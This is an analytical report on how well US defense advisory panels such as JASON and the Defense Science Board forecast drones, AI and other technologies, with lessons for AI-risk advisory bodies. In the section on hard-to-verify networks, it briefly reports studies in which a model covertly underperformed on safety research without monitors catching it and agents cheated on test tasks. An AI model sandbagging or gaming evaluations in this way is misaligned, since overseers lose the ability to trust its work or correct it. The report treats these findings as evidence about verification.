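The Defense Science Board's 2012 task force had made more specific forecasts, because the Pentagon had asked it how autonomy might help enemies. It warned that adversaries could make small drones as fast as the United States destroyed them, and at much lower cost. Apart from fighters and surface-to-air missiles, US forces had few defenses against them. Enemy drones could also expose troops to ambush and force them to disperse. The task force saw the advantage of numbers for the United States too: "even if several are lost or distracted, some will succeed".

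All of this has happened. Ukraine produced roughly two million drones in 2024, and by 2025 its officials attributed most Russian casualties to small drones. Watling and Reynolds of RUSI, a British defense research institute, estimated that year that 60 to 80% of Ukraine's first-person-view drones, which pilots steer by camera, failed to reach their targets. But if each drone costs $500 and 70% fail, Ukraine spends about $1,700 for each one that reaches its target, far less than the price of the vehicle it attacks.

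US forces have had the same problem. From late 2023, Navy ships in the Red Sea fired missiles costing about $2 million each at Houthi drones that cost perhaps $20,000 to $50,000. In January 2024, a drone killed three American soldiers at a base in Jordan. The Pentagon had begun a program in 2023 to acquire thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, but it reportedly received only hundreds in that time.

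The task force also thought that a "significant triggering event" could make ground and sea drones spread as quickly as aerial ones had. It was right about the effect such an event could have, though it did not predict the event itself. Ukraine, which had almost no navy left, used explosive drone boats to sink several Russian warships and help drive the fleet out of the western Black Sea.

It underestimated the military value of smuggled drones. Following Peter Singer's book *Wired for War*, it considered an enemy smuggling cheap drones into the United States and flying them over military bases. It predicted that this would cause great alarm but would "probably not provide much actual military counterforce utility". In June 2025 Ukraine hid more than 100 drones in trucks, drove them deep into Russia and attacked bombers at several air bases. US officials estimated that the drones hit up to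 20 aircraft and destroyed about 10. This attack was on Russia rather than the United States, but Russia also has large air defenses and bases far from the front.

The war is weaker evidence about autonomy, because people still steer most of the drones. The task force expected jamming to make autonomy more valuable, since a drone that can finish its mission alone does not need a radio link. This has begun to happen. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, estimated in 2025 that automatic guidance could raise a drone's chance of hitting its target from 10–20% to 70–80%. But both sides also found a simpler way around jamming, which is to control the drone through miles of optical fiber that it unrolls behind it.

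### JASON on general AI

JASON heard three days of unclassified briefings in June and July 2016, mostly from academics. It saw a revolution in deep learning but "no present signs of any corresponding revolution in AGI." This was a fair description of the research then called AGI, much of which tried to build explicit models of human thought. AlphaGo, the program that had beaten a Go champion that March, could only play Go.

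JASON also tentatively forecast that the new technologies "may impact AGI only modestly", which turned out to be wrong. The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) identifies the transformer, a network design introduced in 2017, as a major breakthrough. OpenAI used it in 2018 for GPT-1, an early language model. Such a model learns mainly by predicting the next piece of a text. Doing this well requires grammar, facts and some reasoning, so a single model can perform many tasks it wasn't separately trained for.

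By late 2026 general-purpose models were completing software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more, and solving famous open problems in mathematics. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that one of the company's models had found, with no human input, the core of an algorithm that refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture computer scientists had relied on for about 25 years.

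Whether this counts as AGI depends on the definition. JASON defined AGI as a machine that could "successfully perform any task that a human might do", which would include physical work, and no system can do that yet. In November 2026, Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, put the chance of a minimal form of AGI before 2028 at 65%. But JASON's forecast was about the effect of deep learning on progress toward AGI, and that effect has been very large.

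Few official bodies made better forecasts at the time. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019) still told Congress that experts generally expected general AI to be "many decades" away.

### Networks that are hard to verify

JASON's technical warnings were its best work. It wrote that deep learning was weak on reliability, accountability, resistance to attack and other qualities that engineers normally design for. Nobody can read a network's learned weights the way they would read a program. Two networks trained differently for the same job would probably give different outputs for unusual inputs, and nobody could know how either would respond to every possible input.

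JASON illustrated this with a picture of a panda, which a network identified correctly with 57.7% confidence. After researchers made a change too faint for people to see, the network identified the picture as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

One explanation is that an image contains so many numbers. Suppose a network's score for "gibbon" is a weighted sum of n numbers that describe the image, and the average size of the weights is m. An attacker who changes every number by a small amount ε, always in the direction that raises the score, increases it by

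ε × m × n

In JASON's example, a color image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, n is 3 million. With ε = 0.007, the total change is 21,000 times m, even though no single pixel has changed noticeably. Real networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but they often behave like one when the input changes only slightly.

The Federation of American Scientists described the difficulty of proving AI safe and reliable as a major obstacle to the Pentagon's plans. It remains a major obstacle. Eight years later, the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) set out a research agenda for safety-critical uses. More capable models also fail in ways that JASON did not describe. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) found that one of its models did worse work on some safety research without saying so, and that the company's monitors mostly missed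 this. The security company Gray Swan reported in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026) that AI agents cheated on its test tasks in 0.8% to 62.8% of runs, depending on the model.

Later panels shared JASON's concern. In a December 2017 study of health care, JASON recommended testing medical AI in conditions that differed from its training data. In 2019, the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of technology executives and academics formed in 2016, proposed that military AI should be reliable and that people should be able to shut it off if it misbehaved. The Pentagon adopted the board's principles in 2020, but they set a goal without solving the problem of verification.

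### The advice on what to fund

JASON advised the Pentagon to keep its spending on AGI "modest" and to spend much more on systems that help people do their work.

JASON favored modest spending because it thought AGI was not advancing rapidly. A stronger reason was that private companies would have outspent the Pentagon anyway. The Congressional Research Service put the Pentagon's unclassified AI investments at $927 million for fiscal year 2020, while US venture capitalists had invested an estimated $8 billion in AI in 2018. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four companies that make general-purpose models. It got the technology without having paid for most of the research, but it now depends on a few suppliers. JASON partly anticipated this when it found that only large organizations could do some of the leading research.

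JASON's advice to use AI to help people rather than replace them has held up well in one respect. The Pentagon's Project Maven began in 2017 by using AI to help analysts search drone video, and grew into a system that helps military staffs choose targets. But JASON treated general AI and human assistance as competing uses of money, and the same language models turned out to be useful for both.

Keeping people involved has not removed the danger of error. Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and that one strike killed about 120 children at a school. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir, which makes the software, says there is no evidence that it was at fault, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by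 late November. JASON had warned in 2017 that some errors are much worse than others and that developers rarely anticipate all the serious ones, but it is not yet clear whether this was such a case.

### The remark about existential threats

After mentioning the fears of Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, JASON wrote in its most quoted sentence that to most computer scientists the claimed existential threats from AI "seem at best uninformed". It added that these fears came from predictions about AGI, a small area of research, and did not match the directions in which AI was advancing fastest.

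Press coverage turned this into a forecast. Motherboard ran the headline *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity*, an assurance JASON had not given. The Federation of American Scientists also went beyond JASON's findings by adding that a revolt of robots might be "permanently in the realm of fiction".

The remark probably overstated professional opinion. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. One question summarized an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a highly capable machine with badly chosen goals could do great harm. About 70% of respondents thought the argument pointed to at least a moderately important problem, but about 63% thought that working on that problem at the time was less valuable than working on others in the field. JASON would have had better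 support for the claim that most researchers did not consider the threat urgent.

Opinion has since shifted. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers later that year, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, depending on how the question was worded. Yann LeCun, another deep-learning pioneer, and other prominent researchers consider such fears badly mistaken.

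Events have not settled the dispute. AI has not caused a catastrophe on that scale, but those who worry about one are mostly concerned with more capable systems than today's. In October 2026 the evaluation group METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned goals in its models had been low as of July. METR's main reason was that the models' abilities were limited, not that safeguards or training had made them safe. The rise of general-purpose models has undermined one of JASON's reasons for dismissing the threat, its belief that AI was not moving in that direction, though this doesn't show that the threat is real.

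| What the panel wrote | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| DSB, 2012: cheap drones would give weaker enemies a cost advantage | They did in Ukraine and the Red Sea | Right direction, no date given |
| DSB, 2012: smuggled drones would have little military value | Ukraine destroyed bombers with them in 2025 | Wrong |
| DSB, 2016: cars with limited self-driving might be common by 2017 | Many could steer on freeways, but a driver had to supervise | Hit on a generous reading, false alarm on a strict one |
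| JASON, 2017: policy limited self-driving cars more than technology did | The technology needed years more work | Wrong |
| JASON, 2017: AGI was not advancing rapidly | True of the research that used the name | Correct claim about the present, on a narrow reading |
| JASON, 2017: deep learning might affect AGI only modestly | It produced general-purpose models within a few years | Wrong |
| JASON, 2017: neural networks are hard to verify | They still are | Right direction, no date given |
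| JASON, 2017: most computer scientists thought existential fears uninformed | A survey from 2016 suggests more concern | Claim about opinion, probably overstated |

### What could JASON have known in January 2017?

Nobody had yet shown that a language model could become a general-purpose assistant, so it would be unfair to expect JASON to have predicted one. But several clues were available, some of them in JASON's own report.

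JASON explained how to train a network on language by showing it sentences one word at a time and having it predict the next word. It noted that such a network could then translate or answer questions. Later models learned essentially through this next-word prediction, which removes much of the need for human labels because the text itself supplies the right answer. JASON did not connect the method with AGI or with its own finding that deep learning depended on large labeled data sets.

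JASON also wrote that networks became more accurate as they and their training data grew, and that the main limit was computing power. Doubling both the network and the data takes four times as much computation. The networks of the day were small enough to train within two weeks on 8 to 16 graphics chips, which was a limit on budgets and not on physics. JASON put the work of training a network at up to about 10²¹ operations. Training a language model takes roughly six operations for each learned number and each piece of text. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion learned numbers and trained on 300 billion pieces of text:

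6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3 × 10²³ operations

This is about 300 times JASON's upper figure from three years earlier. JASON could have asked what a company might achieve by spending hundreds of times as much. The answer would have been uncertain, because researchers at Baidu did not publish broad evidence of a regular relationship between size and accuracy until December 2017. JASON's own table of ImageNet winners was also mixed evidence, since the computation per image grew about 15-fold between 2012 and 2015 but the number of learned values in the winning networks hardly changed.

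In one passage, JASON nearly drew the right conclusion. It described a photograph of a street musician and wrote that no machine could discuss whether a passerby was about to give him money. But it added that a large enough record of human activity might make this possible without a separate breakthrough in general intelligence. By 2023, commercial models could discuss pictures in this way.

Some well-funded researchers already expected more. DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014, and OpenAI, which began in 2015 with pledges of $1 billion, had both named general AI as their goal. Legg had been predicting since about 2010 that human-level AI was as likely as not by 2028. JASON discussed DeepMind's game-playing programs at length, but it described general AI as an area with little funding and more publicity than success.

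Expert surveys gave a wide range of dates. Müller and Bostrom's survey, published in 2014, had a median estimate of an even chance of human-level AI by 2040 to 2050, though some of those surveyed were already AGI enthusiasts. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran an AI research institute, asked fellows of the main American AI society when machines would far surpass people in almost every field. Of the 80 who answered, none said within ten years and 92.5% said more than 25 years or never, which supported JASON's view that the matter was not urgent. The survey by Grace and colleagues, published a few months after JASON's report, gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task within nine years.

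JASON also heard from a dissenter, Russell, who spoke to the group on July 6, 2016, about the prospects for general intelligence. Two years earlier he had co-written a newspaper article with Hawking and others that warned against dismissing the danger of highly intelligent machines. JASON named Hawking and Musk, neither of them an AI researcher, as the people who were worried. It did not tell the Pentagon that Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook, was worried too.

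## Which institutional features went with good and bad forecasts

In a rough check against the eight cases, no institutional feature, such as who chose the members or how long the panel worked, cleanly separates the good forecasts from the bad ones. Short forecast horizons and access to test results have the best support as explanations for good forecasts, but most of the evidence about horizons comes from other studies.

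The table includes one study from each case. The recent reports on AI count as two cases because the Defense Science Board (DSB) wrote one and JASON the other. Independence is rated low where the sponsor approved the members, medium where the Academies appointed them, and high where the panel chose its own members.

| Study | Who set the question | Did members work in the field? | Secret or company data | Independence from sponsor | Horizon | Duration | Dissent | Duty to reply | Record |
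|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles: von Kármán's group, 1945 | General Arnold | Yes | Captured German research | Low | 10–20 years | About a year | None known | None | Right about range, wrong about wings |
| Guided weapons: DSB, 1976 | Pentagon | Yes, some for contractors | Secret military data | Low | Not stated | One summer | None known | None | Right about radar, omitted satellite guidance |
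| Machine intelligence: DSB, 1984 | Pentagon, with DARPA | Some | Laboratory and company briefings | Low | 10 years or more | Nearly two years | Signed appendices | None | Right about uses, wrong about method |
| STAR21, 1992 | Army | Yes | Members from industry | Medium | 10–30 years | Four years | Groups disagreed in print | None | About a third right on timing |
| Computer security: DSB, 1996 | Pentagon | Yes | Results of test attacks | Low | About 10 years | About a year | None known | None | Accurate |
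| Hafnium: JASON, 1999 | An arms control official | In the underlying physics | Mainly a published experiment | High | 20 years | Months | None known | None | Correct |
| Autonomy: DSB, 2012 | Pentagon | Yes, some for contractors | Military and contractor briefings | Low | Not stated | Over two years | None known | None | Right about cheap drones, omitted neural networks |
| AI: JASON, 2017 | Pentagon | Members not named | Unclassified, mostly academic briefings | High | Mostly not stated | About seven months | Left out a dissenting expert | None | Right about verification, wrong about general AI |

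### Who set the question

A sponsor who frames the question can narrow what a panel considers. Officials set the question in all eight cases, so this can't explain why some forecasts did better than others, but it may explain some omissions. The 1976 task force, for example, may have left out satellite guidance because the Pentagon asked it how to stop tanks, and satellite guidance is of little use against a moving tank.

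Whether a panel agreed with its sponsor is a poor guide to whether its answer was right. Trevor Gardner wanted the Atlas missile and Peter Zimmerman doubted the hafnium bomb. Each got the answer he expected, and both answers were right. In 2017 JASON rejected its sponsor's assumption that the Pentagon needed a science of general machine intelligence, and that assumption now looks sounder than JASON's reply.

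Panels can also choose their own questions. POGO's *JASON and the Bureaucrats* recounts that some JASON members grew nervous in 1967 about talk of using nuclear weapons in Vietnam, including a senior officer's remark that it might be good to "toss in a nuke from time to time". Four members then wrote a study on their own initiative, arguing that such weapons would gain the United States little and could expose its forces to nuclear attack. The United States did not use them, so we cannot know whether the warning was accurate.

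Weinbaum, Myers and Shelton (2022), in *Reimagining Defense Advisory Boards*, interviewed 16 current and former Pentagon officials about what made boards useful. They concluded that the ideal topic is specific and one the secretary of defense already cares deeply about. This is sensible advice for getting a report read, but a secretary is unlikely to care about a technology that nobody has mentioned yet. A board that took only such topics would probably miss more disruptive technologies.

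### Whether members worked in the field

Specialists know which problems researchers have solved, but they may also favor the approach they have spent their careers on. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) analyzed about 28,000 forecasts by 284 experts on politics and economics. Experts forecasting in their own specialty were hardly more accurate than those from other fields. Experts who explained most events with one big idea did worse than those who drew on several. In 2023 Tetlock and colleagues reported that, in forecasts looking up to 25 years ahead, specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders.

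Panels that included specialists in the subject did not always forecast well. Nuclear physicists correctly rejected the hafnium bomb, and computer specialists correctly described the Pentagon's networks. But the 2012 task force, which included specialists in machine learning, did not mention neural networks. In 1984 Frederick Brooks, a computer scientist who did not specialize in AI, predicted what would be in wide use by the early 1990s better than some of the enthusiasts did, but he was too pessimistic about driverless vehicles. JASON's 2017 report does not name its authors, so outsiders can't tell how many of them worked in AI.

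A panel clearly needs people who understand the main technical obstacle. Beyond that, nothing in the cases suggests that adding specialists prevents misses.

### Access to secret or company data

Secret information was decisive in one case. In 1953 John von Neumann and Edward Teller could tell the Scientific Advisory Board (SAB) how light a thermonuclear warhead would soon be, and no one could have forecast missiles well without knowing that. The 1996 task force also benefited from the results of test attacks on military computers.

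Other private information misled people. From German research, von Kármán's group concluded correctly that a transoceanic rocket was feasible, but wrongly that it should have wings. Supporters of the hafnium bomb cited a secret Russian site of unknown purpose, while JASON reached the right answer using little more than a published experiment and nuclear theory. In 2016 the DSB repeated IBM's description of Watson for Oncology. IBM's internal documents would have been more useful, since they later turned out to describe unsafe recommendations by the system.

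JASON heard only unclassified briefings before its 2017 report, but lack of access to secret information was probably not its main problem. The ambitions of DeepMind and OpenAI were public, and JASON itself described the training method that later produced general-purpose models.

Access therefore helped a panel when it provided measurements, especially ones made by people trying to find faults, and helped much less when it provided a supporter's claims in confidence.

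### Independence from the sponsor

An independent panel can give an unwelcome answer without fear of losing its members. Finkbeiner called JASON the world's most independent defense science advisers. Russell Hemley, then JASON's chair, told National Public Radio that the group's independence and range of talent often led to "very original perspectives". The Federation of American Scientists has argued that nobody can skew JASON's studies by appointing political allies, because JASON picks its own members, but that this does not guarantee JASON will be right.

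JASON's two studies in the table support that caution, since the same arrangements produced a correct forecast about hafnium and a wrong one about general AI. Groups with less independence also did well. The Pentagon approved the members of the 1996 task force, who then reported that Pentagon administrators failed to notice 98% of test break-ins. Gardner picked the Teapot Committee partly to win over skeptics, and its forecast was only slightly too cautious.

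Independence from the sponsor also differs from independence from companies. JASON's refusal to admit DARPA's candidates protected it from sponsor pressure. The DSB's 1976 task force had a member from a company whose missile it was considering, and the DSB's formal rules about the Pentagon did not make that person neutral.

Bruce Smith, a political scientist, argued in *The Advisers* (1992) that outside scientists have the most effect when they work closely with officials who want their help. The cases fit this well. Bernard Schriever was present when the SAB heard about the new warhead, and he spent the following months using the news to start a missile program. JASON wrote its hafnium report for an arms control agency, and DARPA ignored it. Some distance from the sponsor may make it easier for a panel to reject a bad idea, but too much makes it easier for officials to ignore the panel's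 advice.

In *The Fifth Branch* (1990), a study of advisers to American environmental and drug regulators, Sheila Jasanoff questioned whether advisers can keep science apart from policy, arguing that they and the agencies negotiate where one ends and the other begins. JASON is supposed to stay out of policy, but in some of the weaker passages of its 2017 report, it advised the Pentagon on how much to spend and dismissed public fears about AI. The committees Jasanoff studied mostly assessed existing hazards, so her book is better evidence about how advice gains authority than about how to forecast.

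Independence had no visible effect on the accuracy of the panels' forecasts in this record. It probably has more effect on whether a panel will report an unwelcome finding, which is reason enough to want it.

### Horizon

More can go wrong over a longer period. If a forecast has a 5% chance each year of being overturned by a surprise, it has a 77% chance of holding up for 5 years (0.95⁵) but only a 36% chance for 20 years (0.95²⁰).

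The best evidence comes from the larger collections of forecasts. In Fye and colleagues' collection, forecasts that looked more than ten years ahead succeeded less than half as often as shorter-range ones. Tetlock has written that his experts' accuracy fell toward chance for forecasts about five years ahead.

JASON's hafnium forecast held for 20 years because it depended on nuclear physics, where the chance of a surprise was much lower than 5% a year. If that chance was 0.1% a year, the forecast had a 98% chance of lasting 20 years. The DSB was wrong even over a short horizon in 2016, when it suggested that large numbers of cars might drive themselves in limited circumstances by 2017.

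The forecast horizon matters most when success depends on research that nobody has done yet. It has the strongest evidence of any feature, though the eight cases alone would not establish this because three of the studies gave few or no dates.

### Duration of the study

A long study can examine more evidence but can be out of date by the time it is published. If a panel forecasts five years ahead and takes four years to publish, its readers get one year's notice.

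The reviewers of STAR21 blamed its four-year schedule for some of its errors. The SAB's nuclear weapons panel needed only about five months in 1953 to confirm that a light warhead was feasible. But JASON took about seven months over its 2017 report and misjudged general AI, while the 1996 task force took about a year and did well. The quick studies also tended to address narrower questions, so it is hard to tell whether speed helped.

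When a panel stops collecting evidence may matter more than how long it spends collecting it. The 2012 task force ended its briefings in October 2011, a year before a neural network won the ImageNet contest. Another year of briefings could have led it to add a page about neural networks, but would not have helped much unless it had also invited different briefers.

### Dissent

Disagreement contains information that a single agreed forecast throws away. Suppose three members expect a technology in 10, 20 and 30 years, and it arrives in 18. Their average forecast is 20 years, which is wrong by only 2 years, although the members are wrong by 8, 2 and 12. In general,

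(error of the average)² = average squared error − variance of the forecasts

Here the average squared error is 70.7 and the variance is 66.7. The difference is 4, the square of the average forecast's error of 2. The variance measures how widely the forecasts are spread, so disagreement makes the average forecast more accurate as long as it doesn't come from adding worse forecasts.

When members negotiate a date in a meeting, a forceful member can pull everybody else toward one view. To prevent this, panels would have to collect individual estimates before the discussion, but none of the eight studies published any. The signed appendices of 1984 came closest, and the members' dispute probably made the main report more cautious about machine vision. In contrast, JASON left Stuart Russell's concerns out of its 2017 report.

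These two cases support recording dissent, but they don't show that it made the forecasts more accurate, since the 1984 task force still chose the wrong method.

### Whether anyone had to respond

Nobody was required to respond to any of the eight studies, so this can't explain the differences between them, but it may help explain why the panels as a group did not improve. If someone had to reply, members would have a reason to write recommendations that a reader can check, and later members would learn what happened to earlier advice.

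A forecasting tournament that the US intelligence agencies' research arm began in 2011 provides evidence that feedback helps. Tetlock and colleagues ran the winning team, which asked thousands of volunteers for probabilities and scored them as events unfolded. Training, teamwork and grouping the best forecasters together all improved accuracy. But most of the questions had answers within about a year, whereas a panel member who forecasts 20 years ahead may not live to learn the result.

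A sponsor's response to a board's advice also doesn't measure how accurate the board's forecasts were. Blank (2021) urged Pentagon leaders to review regularly whether the boards had "delivered real value to the mission". A board with a poor forecasting record could pass that review by giving useful advice about purchasing. Larry Wright's 2001 check on the 1996 recommendations came closer to testing forecasts, because it included new evidence about whether the networks were still vulnerable.

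### Does the technology matter more than the panel?

Forecasters may have done well or badly mainly because some technologies are easier to predict than others. Electronics improved at a steady rate for decades, so a mistake about the rate had limited consequences. A forecaster who thought computing power doubled every 2 years, when it actually took 2.2, would expect a 32-fold improvement in 10 years and see it in 11. But a weapon that depends on an unsolved problem can be decades late or never arrive.

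Kott and Perconti's scores and Richard Albright's figures both fit this explanation, since forecasts about information technology did better than the rest. The eight cases provide little evidence about space, because none of the studies in the table was mainly about spaceflight.

Comparing a single panel's forecasts about different technologies is one way to test the explanation. The 1976 task force was right to be confident about radar and to doubt the submunitions. Von Kármán's group was right about supersonic flight but wrong about nuclear engines for pilotless aircraft. The members' access and independence can't explain the differences within either study. JASON was right about hafnium in 1999 and wrong about general AI in 2017, though it chose its members the same way both times.

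Forecasters sometimes disagreed about the same technology. STAR21's electronics group saw more promise in neural networks than its computing group did, and Vannevar Bush disagreed with von Kármán's group about missiles. So forecasters' judgment also mattered. But RAND and the Teapot Committee, two very different organizations, reached much the same conclusion about Atlas from much the same evidence about warheads.

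The type of technology therefore seems to explain forecasting success better than the panel's structure does, but dividing technologies into electronics and weapons is too crude. The 1984 task force reasonably extrapolated that computers would get much faster, but misjudged how people would make them intelligent. In 2017 JASON had no established trend for predicting what a language model would do with far more computing power. Panels did best on questions they could mostly answer from a physical law, a measured trend or a working prototype, and had more trouble when researchers still had to discover how to make something work.

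### How much eight cases can show

Eight cases are too few to support a statistical finding, and the studies don't divide cleanly into good and bad. Suppose they did, with four good and four bad, and that four of the eight had some feature. There are 70 ways to choose four studies out of eight, so by luck alone the feature would match the good studies perfectly one time in 70, and the bad studies just as often. With eight unrelated features of this kind, the chance that at least one matches perfectly in either direction is 1 − (68/70)⁸, or about 21%.

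The sample is also biased toward well-known cases with public records, which probably include more striking successes and failures than a random sample would. Many other reports are classified, and agencies withhold some unclassified ones too. Aftergood (2019), in *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel*, notes that the Agriculture Department refused to release an unclassified 2016 JASON report on ways of evaluating crop production.

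There is also no control group, because the Pentagon did not give the same question to two panels that differed only in their independence or schedule. Sponsors choose which panel gets which question, so JASON may look good at rejecting devices partly because agencies send it ones that violate known physics. A sponsor who wanted better evidence could give one question to two differently organized groups and keep both sets of forecasts to check at their target dates.

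### How the boards have changed since 2019

The Pentagon's treatment of its advisers has changed a good deal since 2019, mostly in ways that make their positions less secure.

On March 28, 2019, days before JASON's umbrella contract expired, the Pentagon cancelled the bidding for a five-year renewal and offered to pay for a single study instead. In Defense News' *Pentagon confirms it is ending the Jason advisory contract* (2019), a spokesperson said that the Pentagon's requirements had changed and that buying only the one study it now needed made "the most economic sense".

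Aftergood called the decision part of a wider effort by federal agencies to limit independent advice. *Gang of Lawmakers Seeks Answers on JASON Transfer to NNSA* (Leone, 2019) reports that 28 lawmakers, mostly Democrats, asked the Pentagon to explain the decision. Others doubted that JASON was as important as its admirers believed. Loren DeJonge Schulman, a former Pentagon official, told Defense News that it was worth asking who had commissioned JASON's studies and whether they were useful. A former intelligence official had come across only one JASON study in more than a decade of work and thought its findings "didn't really represent reality". One study is weak evidence, but JASON doesn't track what happens to its advice, so its defenders had no systematic evidence to offer in reply.

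The agency that maintains US nuclear weapons kept JASON going with an eight-month, $5 million contract for three studies (ExchangeMonitor, *NNSA Awards MITRE Corp. $5M Contract for JASON Studies*, 2019). Congress then told the Pentagon to resume supporting JASON. By 2026 the group had about 70 members, and the Pentagon was looking for an organization to manage it after August (HigherGov, *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*). A separate order that began in March provides up to $7.0 million for JASON's management until the end of February 2027 (HigherGov, 2026). JASON still chooses its members but depends on the Pentagon to renew the arrangement.

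The Navy closed its research advisory committee on April 1, 2019, after 73 years, without giving a reason in the official notice. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) quoted a Navy official who thought a reorganization had left the committee vulnerable to closure. The Navy had made it a subcommittee of a policy panel, so it closed when the Navy secretary abolished the panel.

The committee had also just criticized the Navy, reporting in November 2018 that the Naval Research Laboratory had leaking buildings, no strategic plan for science and little contact with senior officers. The Navy refused to release the report. Aftergood obtained a copy and wrote in *Navy Lab's Future Is At Risk, Report Warns* (2020) that the Navy had "eliminated the messenger". The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that the criticism caused the committee's closure. The laboratory said it had been acting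 on many of the committee's findings.

In late 2020 Christopher Miller, the acting defense secretary, removed longtime members of several other boards and replaced many of them with supporters of President Trump, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported. On January 30, 2021, the new secretary, Lloyd Austin, dismissed nearly all board members the Pentagon had appointed, several hundred people. His order covered the DSB, the SAB, the Army Science Board and the Defense Innovation Board.

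In the Department of Defense memo *DoD Advisory Committees* (2021), Austin wrote that he wanted to make sure each committee provided value. Officials also acknowledged a political motive, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. They were responding to the number and "frenetic" quality of the last-minute Trump appointments. Removing everyone was a blunt response, because the science boards also lost members who had nothing to do with the dispute.

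Pete Hegseth similarly dismissed members of the Pentagon's advisory committees in April 2025. In the Department of Defense's *Concluding Service of DoD Advisory Committee Members* (2025), he wrote that the Pentagon needed "fresh thinking to drive bold changes". The deputy secretary could keep individual members needed for national security. Maher (2025), in *Pentagon orders sweeping cuts of DOD advisory group members*, described the dismissals as the latest in a "tit-for-tat" series that began in 2020.

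Defense secretaries Austin and Hegseth both ordered reviews of the boards. Austin wanted a business case for each board, and Hegseth's staff asked for costs, membership, completed work and a page on how the advice had served the country and the president's goals. Neither order included a check of whether the boards' past forecasts had been right.

In January 2026 Hegseth merged the DSB and the Defense Innovation Board into the Science, Technology and Innovation Board. The War Department described the change as a move away from "indecisive overlapping groups" that delayed results. The two boards had both advised on software and AI, but the Defense Innovation Board brought in business leaders and held public meetings, while the DSB mostly met in private.

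In Defense One's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding*, a former senior defense official objected that the new board was entirely white and mostly male, and thought this would damage its public credibility. The article also noted that the Pentagon's new AI strategy did not mention the ethical principles the Defense Innovation Board had proposed.

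The merger changed little about the board's formal independence. The charter of the Science, Technology and Innovation Board, filed on February 25, 2026, still limits the board to 40 members, requires their appointments to be renewed every year, and restricts its work to written tasks from Pentagon leaders. The new board's estimated cost is about $7.1 million a year, up from about $3.7 million for the DSB in 2022, but it also does the work of the Defense Innovation Board. One of its two permanent subcommittees covers disruptive technologies, among other subjects.

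The dismissals probably matter more than the charter. Members who expect to leave with the next administration have less reason to care how a ten-year forecast turns out, and dismissing a whole board at once removes the people who remember its earlier mistakes. Some experience has survived, since the Science, Technology and Innovation Board's website lists 18 members, including James Gosler, who helped lead the DSB's 2013 study of cyber attack. The SAB also continues, and *DAF Names 14 Scientific Advisory Board Members* (Smith, 2026) reported new appointments to it in July.

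Little about the new board's work is public. The Department of Defense announced that the board would spend three days in May 2026 considering whether missile-testing facilities on Kwajalein Atoll, in the Pacific, should join the Pentagon's official list of major test ranges. Congress had asked for this assessment, which concerns the management of existing facilities rather than future technology. The department scheduled another closed meeting for July. In September, Hegseth assigned a study of future battlefields to a separate panel, Project Meridian.

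## What the record implies for advice to governments on AI risk

Since 2023 governments have created several bodies to tell them what AI can do and what harm it might cause. The record of the defense panels suggests some inexpensive ways to improve this advice. But private companies hold much of the evidence on AI, and AI is changing faster than most of the technologies the panels studied.

### Who advises governments on AI

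| Body | Who chooses the people | Evidence it can see | How often it reports | Forecasts that can be scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | A chair leads the writers; governments nominate an advisory panel | Mostly published research | About once a year, with shorter updates | Scenarios for 2030, without probabilities |
| UN scientific panel on AI | The General Assembly | Mostly published research | Every year | Not required |
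| EU scientific panel | The European Commission | Published research, and company data if the Commission requests it | Alerts when it suspects a serious risk | Not required |
| UK AI Security Institute | The government hires staff | Models that companies let it test | As it finishes tests | Mostly measurements and trends |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | The government hires staff | Models that companies let it test | As it finishes tests | Mostly measurements |

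The countries at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park asked for the International AI Safety Report, which is chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. According to a summary by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated one member of the advisory panel. More than 100 experts contributed, and they had full discretion over the content. The full report, Bengio (2026), *International AI Safety Report 2026*, states that the nominees gave "technical feedback only" and that the report endorses no particular policy. The writers are therefore fairly independent of governments, although the British government commissioned the report and its AI Security Institute houses the secretariat (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and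 Emerging Risks*).

The UN panel has 40 members, whose three-year terms began on February 12, 2026, according to Minkara, of the UN's information center in Washington. UN News (2026) describes the panel's role as scientific rather than regulatory and reports that members serve in a personal capacity. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reports that the General Assembly approved the panel by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. In a preliminary report published in July, the panel found that the companies developing AI conduct many of the safety assessments themselves, according to UNRIC's *AI explained*.

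The EU's scientific panel has a more formal role than the UN panel. EU rules provide for up to 60 experts, independent of AI companies, on renewable two-year terms. If they suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level, they can send the Commission an alert that sets out their reasons. They can also ask the Commission to demand information from a company. This gives them a route to private evidence that the UN panel lacks, but the Commission decides whether to make the demand.

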